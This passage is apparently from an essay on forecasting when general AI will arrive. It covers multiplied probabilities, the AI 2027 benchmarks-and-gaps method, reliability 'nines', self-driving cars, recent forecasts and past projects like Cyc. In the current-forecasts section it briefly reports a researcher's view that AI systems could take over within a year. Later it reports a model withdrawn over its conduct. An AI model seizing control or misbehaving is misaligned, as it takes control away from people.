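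They concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number, and they name two mistakes that would make the result unfair. One is to treat the requirements as independent. Suppose a project has five requirements, each with a 60% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. But suppose they all depend on whether intelligence is easy to build, and there is a 50% chance that it is. If each requirement has a 95% chance when it is easy and a 25% chance when it is hard, each still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all five rises to about 39%. Once the first four have been met, the fifth has about a 95% chance.

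Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their figures already allow for this. For example, they assume that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than we do today. They add that some connections lower the odds, since a country that felt threatened by another's AGI might start a war. But they may not have adjusted the figures enough. Their estimate for the fourth requirement, good robots, assumes a world that already has an AGI that learns faster than people and works for less than $25 an hour. Such an AGI should help greatly in designing robots, so a 60% chance seems low unless the AGI arrives so late that little time remains before 2043.

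The other mistake would be to overlook substitutes. An AGI that learns no faster than a person could spend years learning a trade once, and its developers could then copy it. If this has a 50% chance of being enough when fast learning fails, the chance of meeting that requirement rises from 40% to 70%, and the final estimate rises from 0.4% to 0.7%. A single substitute therefore changes little, but raising the chance of meeting each of the five technical requirements to 80% would bring the estimate to about 12%.

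The choice of target matters more than either mistake. General AI as such doesn't need robots, a low price or new factories. Only the first two requirements clearly apply to it, and their probabilities multiply to 24%, or 9% if we keep all five ways the work could be derailed. By their own numbers, making general AI cheap and widespread accounts for most of the improbability, and inventing it accounts for much less.

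### Adding up the gaps

In April 2025, a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within about two years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains how the group arrived at its dates. It forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding that an AI company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers. Such a system does not have to choose what to research, so it could fall well short of general AI.

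Their "benchmarks and gaps" method has three steps:

1. Forecast when AI will master the research problems in RE-Bench. They defined mastery as a score better than about 95% of human attempts, and their extrapolation gave a date in 2026.
2. List what such a system could still lack as an engineer, and estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.
3. Add the months, then shorten the total to allow for AI's own help with the research.

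The table gives the median estimates for the second step, in months.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | Two professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Working with very large programs | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
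| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The sums understate the likely total because each gap could take much longer than its median but can't take less than zero months. Lifland's range for the first gap alone was 2 to 144 months.

The forecasts in the three columns differ most for work that nobody has packaged as a test. The professional forecasters, from a company called FutureSearch, allowed 18 months for AI to learn to work without ready-made feedback, compared with Jurkovic's three. The gap between doing well on tests and doing this kind of work is much like the one between Luna's abilities and its management of the shop.

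*Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that this way of forecasting has a poor record, because people are bad at guessing what a job requires and discover new gaps after AI has crossed the first ones. According to a reply there, RE-Bench is less obviously far from the real job than earlier tests were, though people once believed the same of chess. The row for "anything else" is meant to cover such surprises, and a forecaster who took the history of AI seriously might make it the longest.

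The method's first results were medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for the professionals. FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* endorses the method but adds that the company's overall median, which allows for factors outside the model, was November 2033. In May 2025 Lifland revised his model after feedback, and its median moved to 2030. Titotal showed that the RE-Bench forecasts did not fit the group's own trend for time horizons, and the forecasters agreed that it might have been better to leave RE-Bench out.

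In December, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in how the model calculated how much AI speeds up research. For a speedup that rises from 1.1 times at the start to 8.5 times at the end, the model should have used 1.87 at the halfway point, but it used 3.06. The bug brought the median forward by about nine months. That shift is small compared with the width of the ranges, but it shows how strongly the forecast depends on the assumption that AI will speed up its own development.

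The forecasters then replaced the model. During 2025, Lifland's personal median for AI that matches top experts at nearly all intellectual work moved from 2031 to 2035. In 2026 the group's dates moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

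By August the AI Futures Project no longer liked to rely on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. It now prefers to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If *u* is the uplift today, *U* is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and *d* is the time in which *u* − 1 doubles, then

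time remaining = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5 months, which give 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The weakest of these estimates is *u*, the uplift. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an internal survey, while a METR experiment found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With the other medians unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives 13 months and an uplift of 1.2 gives 33. This is still a forecast about coding, but it starts from how much AI helps with real work, so it needs fewer guesses about what the tests leave out.

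### The cost of a stricter standard

A system's time horizon depends on the success rate required, so gains in reliability can also be converted into years. If the hazard rate is constant, the task length at which a system succeeds 99% of the time is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about 1/69, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. To succeed 99% of the time on tasks it now completes half the time, the system needs a 50% horizon 69 times as long, which takes about six doublings.

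| Success rate required | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Extra doublings | Delay at 4 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 2.7 | 11 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 2.0 years | 3.6 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 3.1 years | 5.5 years |

Four months is roughly the recent doubling time, and seven months was the average from 2019 to early 2025.

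Suppose the owners of an office want an AI manager that can do a month's work, about 160 hours, as a single job. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching 160 hours takes 3.7 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, then by about May 2027 an AI would have a 50% chance of completing the job. The chance would reach 99% two years later, in spring 2029. If each doubling takes seven months, the dates are spring 2028 and late 2031. On this arithmetic, making the manager reliable enough for the owners to trust takes longer than extending the 50% horizon from 12 hours to a month of work.

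The real delay could be longer. METR's flatter curve for Opus 4.6 puts the 99% horizon about 11 doublings below the 50% horizon, a gap that would take nearly four years to close at four months per doubling. But part of that flatness comes from a few failures on trivial or faulty tasks, so the figure may reflect the test more than the model's abilities.

The calculation also assumes that horizons at every success rate grow equally fast. Lifland and Jurkovic note that the 50% and 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2019 and 2025, doubling every 7 and 7.5 months. Nobody knows whether this holds at 99%, where a single kind of rare mistake could keep the horizon short for years or disappear after one well-chosen change to training.

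Owners can also get reliable results from a less reliable system by having a person review its work. If the reviewer catches nine in ten of the manager's failures, the manager needs only a 90% success rate for the office to reach 99%. That saves 3.4 doublings, or more than a year at four months per doubling, but the owners have to pay the reviewer.

Finally, the doubling time may change. Lifland and Jurkovic considered the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Six doublings that start at four months would then take 19 months instead of 24. If each took 10% longer than the last, they would take 31. The gap grows quickly with more doublings. In the faster case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, so the model predicts an unlimited horizon by then. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that the setting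 for this effect could by itself move the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

### Self-driving cars and the nines

Karpathy's claim that every nine of reliability takes the same amount of work fits this arithmetic well. With a constant hazard, each additional nine requires a horizon ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings, which would take about 13 months at the recent pace and 23 at the older one. His team at Tesla needed roughly 24 months per nine.

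When the podcast's host asked what would take AI agents a decade, Karpathy answered "Actually making it work" (reported in FutureSearch, 2025). He cited self-driving cars, which had good demonstrations very early. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University team crossed the United States in a van that steered itself for 98% of the way, while people worked the pedals. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and that project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in 2020. The service covered one quiet area and came 25 years after the van's motorway trip.

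California's records allow a rough check on the pace. Google told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its test drivers had to take over about once every 1,200 miles in late 2014 and 2015. By 2020 Waymo reported one such case in about 30,000 miles, a 25-fold improvement, or 1.4 nines, in about five years. The next year, when Waymo drove much more in San Francisco, the figure fell to about 8,000 miles. Companies decide which cases they have to report, so the numbers are only a guide. But reliability gained on easy roads evidently doesn't fully carry over to hard ones. This is a serious problem for a general AI, since its makers can't choose all the situations it will face.

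Waymo did get through the remaining nines. By spring 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities. Its researchers reported that year that over nearly 57 million miles its cars had far fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers in the same places. (Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death, so that record was too short to compare deaths.)

In October 2025, Karpathy still thought self-driving was nowhere near finished, noting that there were few cars and that people in remote centres stood by to help them. Critics add that Waymo restricts where its cars can go, and that a low crash rate does not make a car as competent as a driver who can go anywhere. After 30 years, the technology does a valuable job very reliably, but within limits and with people standing by to help.

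The comparison with self-driving cars probably overstates the delay for office work or programming. A self-driving car has to react correctly in real time and a mistake can kill someone, while developers can test a program before anyone uses it. The comparison may fit better for decisions that are hard to undo and rarely give quick feedback, such as dismissing an employee.

### Current forecasts

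In the AI Futures Project's November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

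Their main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

That is a large change to base mainly on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and at the low end AI's contribution is only about 1.2. But several simpler extrapolations, including one of the share of Anthropic's research that AI already automates, also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These extrapolations are not fully independent, since most rely on what AI companies report about themselves.

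thezvi also takes the METR estimate seriously but is more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are treating a real possibility as the expected outcome. The same post reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

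METR had published a slower forecast in February, predicting that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Its model had 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model.

In July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The earlier date is for a single system that passes a set of text and mathematics tests and learns an old video game from less than 100 hours of play. The later date also requires a two-hour conversation in which expert judges can't tell the system from a person, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from the instructions.

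The slowest of the well-known forecasts is in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by then.

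| Forecaster | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes four older tests | August 2028 |
| METR, February 2026 | AI that does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
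| Metaculus, July 2026 | Long conversation, hard exams and robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

Different targets explain some of the spread in dates, but not the largest part of it. The AI Futures Project's target is AI that is better than top experts at virtually everything. That is, if anything, harder than the expert forecasters' target of beating the 90th percentile of professionals, yet the AI Futures Project's date is about twenty years earlier. The two groups disagree about how hard general AI is. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to close any remaining gaps quickly, whereas the expert forecasters' dates allow decades for gaps that more research effort does not close, or for automated researchers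 to be developed in the first place.

Recent experience counts against those who expect slow progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd found that his own 2025 forecasts, which readers had criticised for believing the hype, were also too slow. But forecasters can underestimate next year's scores without overestimating how long it will take to build a machine that can do every job, and Karpathy's argument allows for rapid early progress followed by a long wait.

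In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks the forecasters have been extrapolating from the wrong data. Naam argues that work inside OpenAI and Google is much messier than METR's tasks, and that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. OpenAI's published success rates support the claim that real work is messier. They imply a 50% horizon of around three hours on real work, whereas the best model had reached at least 16 hours on METR's tasks by the spring.

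A fivefold difference is just over two doublings, or about ten months at the recent pace, so a constant gap between tests and real work would hardly change a forecast of 2032. Naam says the gap is growing, which would matter a great deal if it continued, but four months of data from one company aren't enough to show whether it is.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and Cyc

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive usually assume that somebody will build it, but projects that aimed directly at humanlike intelligence have a poor record. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason like experts, hold conversations and translate between languages. The plan was to represent knowledge as logical statements and build machines with many processors that could draw inferences from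 those statements very quickly.

The project spent about ¥54 billion, or more than $400 million at the exchange rate of the time. It met much of its engineering goal, since its last machines performed more than 100 million logical inferences a second. But the machines could not do what was promised in the early publicity, and there was hardly any market for them because ordinary workstations had become faster and cheaper. In 1992 the ministry offered the software to anyone for free.

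American companies had responded to the Japanese plan by setting up a joint research organisation in Texas, and Douglas Lenat went there in 1984 to start Cyc. His earlier programs, AM and EURISKO, had stopped producing good ideas, which he attributed to their lack of common sense. To give Cyc common sense, his staff would enter by hand the things everyone knows, such as that a person can't be in two places at once, until the program had enough of them to learn the rest by reading. Lenat expected it to reach that point in about a decade.

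It never did. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of statements and had taken roughly 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. It was useful in some areas, and his company sold it to businesses and government agencies. Meanwhile, language models learned to predict text and in doing so acquired most of the common sense Lenat had wanted Cyc to have, without anyone writing the rules.

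Neither project crashed, looped or drifted, so they don't support the prediction that early general AI will break down. Both produced systems that worked but were not general. Both relied entirely on the idea that intelligence consists mainly of logical inference over stated facts, and neither a faster machine nor a longer list of facts could show that this idea was wrong. That fits the reading of "much harder" on which an ingredient is missing. It also supports the objection to adding up gaps, because in 1984 there seemed to be only one gap between Cyc and common sense.

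### Selling partial successes and trying again

Today's developers can finance their next attempt partly by selling the last one, whereas Japan's ministry had to justify the whole Fifth Generation budget by a result at the end. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi in *AI #190*. That is about 40 times what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation in ten years, before allowing for inflation. Revenue is not profit, however, and today's developers spend enormous sums on computing power.

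A company also loses less from a failed model than it would from a failed project. According to thezvi's *AI #188*, OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's conduct but still released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as nearly as good as the existing Astra at a much lower price. Customers also find faults that the developer missed.

If attempts are independent and each has a chance *q* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

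*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. By this reasoning, general AI could arrive soon even if most first projects fail, since a company that releases a new model every few months could make 20 attempts in a few years.

However, the attempts are not independent, because most leading companies train similar networks on similar data. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this approach can never produce general AI, and otherwise each attempt has a 10% chance of success. Each attempt still has a 5% chance overall, but 20 attempts now have only a 44% chance of at least one success, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. Correlation makes the argument from repeated attempts too optimistic, because only one attempt needs to succeed but all of them could fail for the same reason. It had the opposite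 effect on the multiplied forecast, which was too pessimistic because every requirement had to be met.

How much today's companies gain from retrying therefore depends on why general AI is hard. If it needs more computing power or greater reliability, each attempt improves the next, and revenue pays for more attempts. If it needs an idea that nobody has had, a company could release 20 good products without getting closer, much as Cyc grew for decades without learning to read. Companies with this much money can also look for new ideas, and language models were a new idea compared with Cyc. But customers reward improvements to what already works, so commercial success could keep a company on the wrong approach for longer than a government budget would.

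A field can succeed even if some of its first companies fail. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was offering driverless taxi rides in San Francisco at about the same time as Waymo. In October 2023, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year, while Waymo continued to operate in San Francisco.
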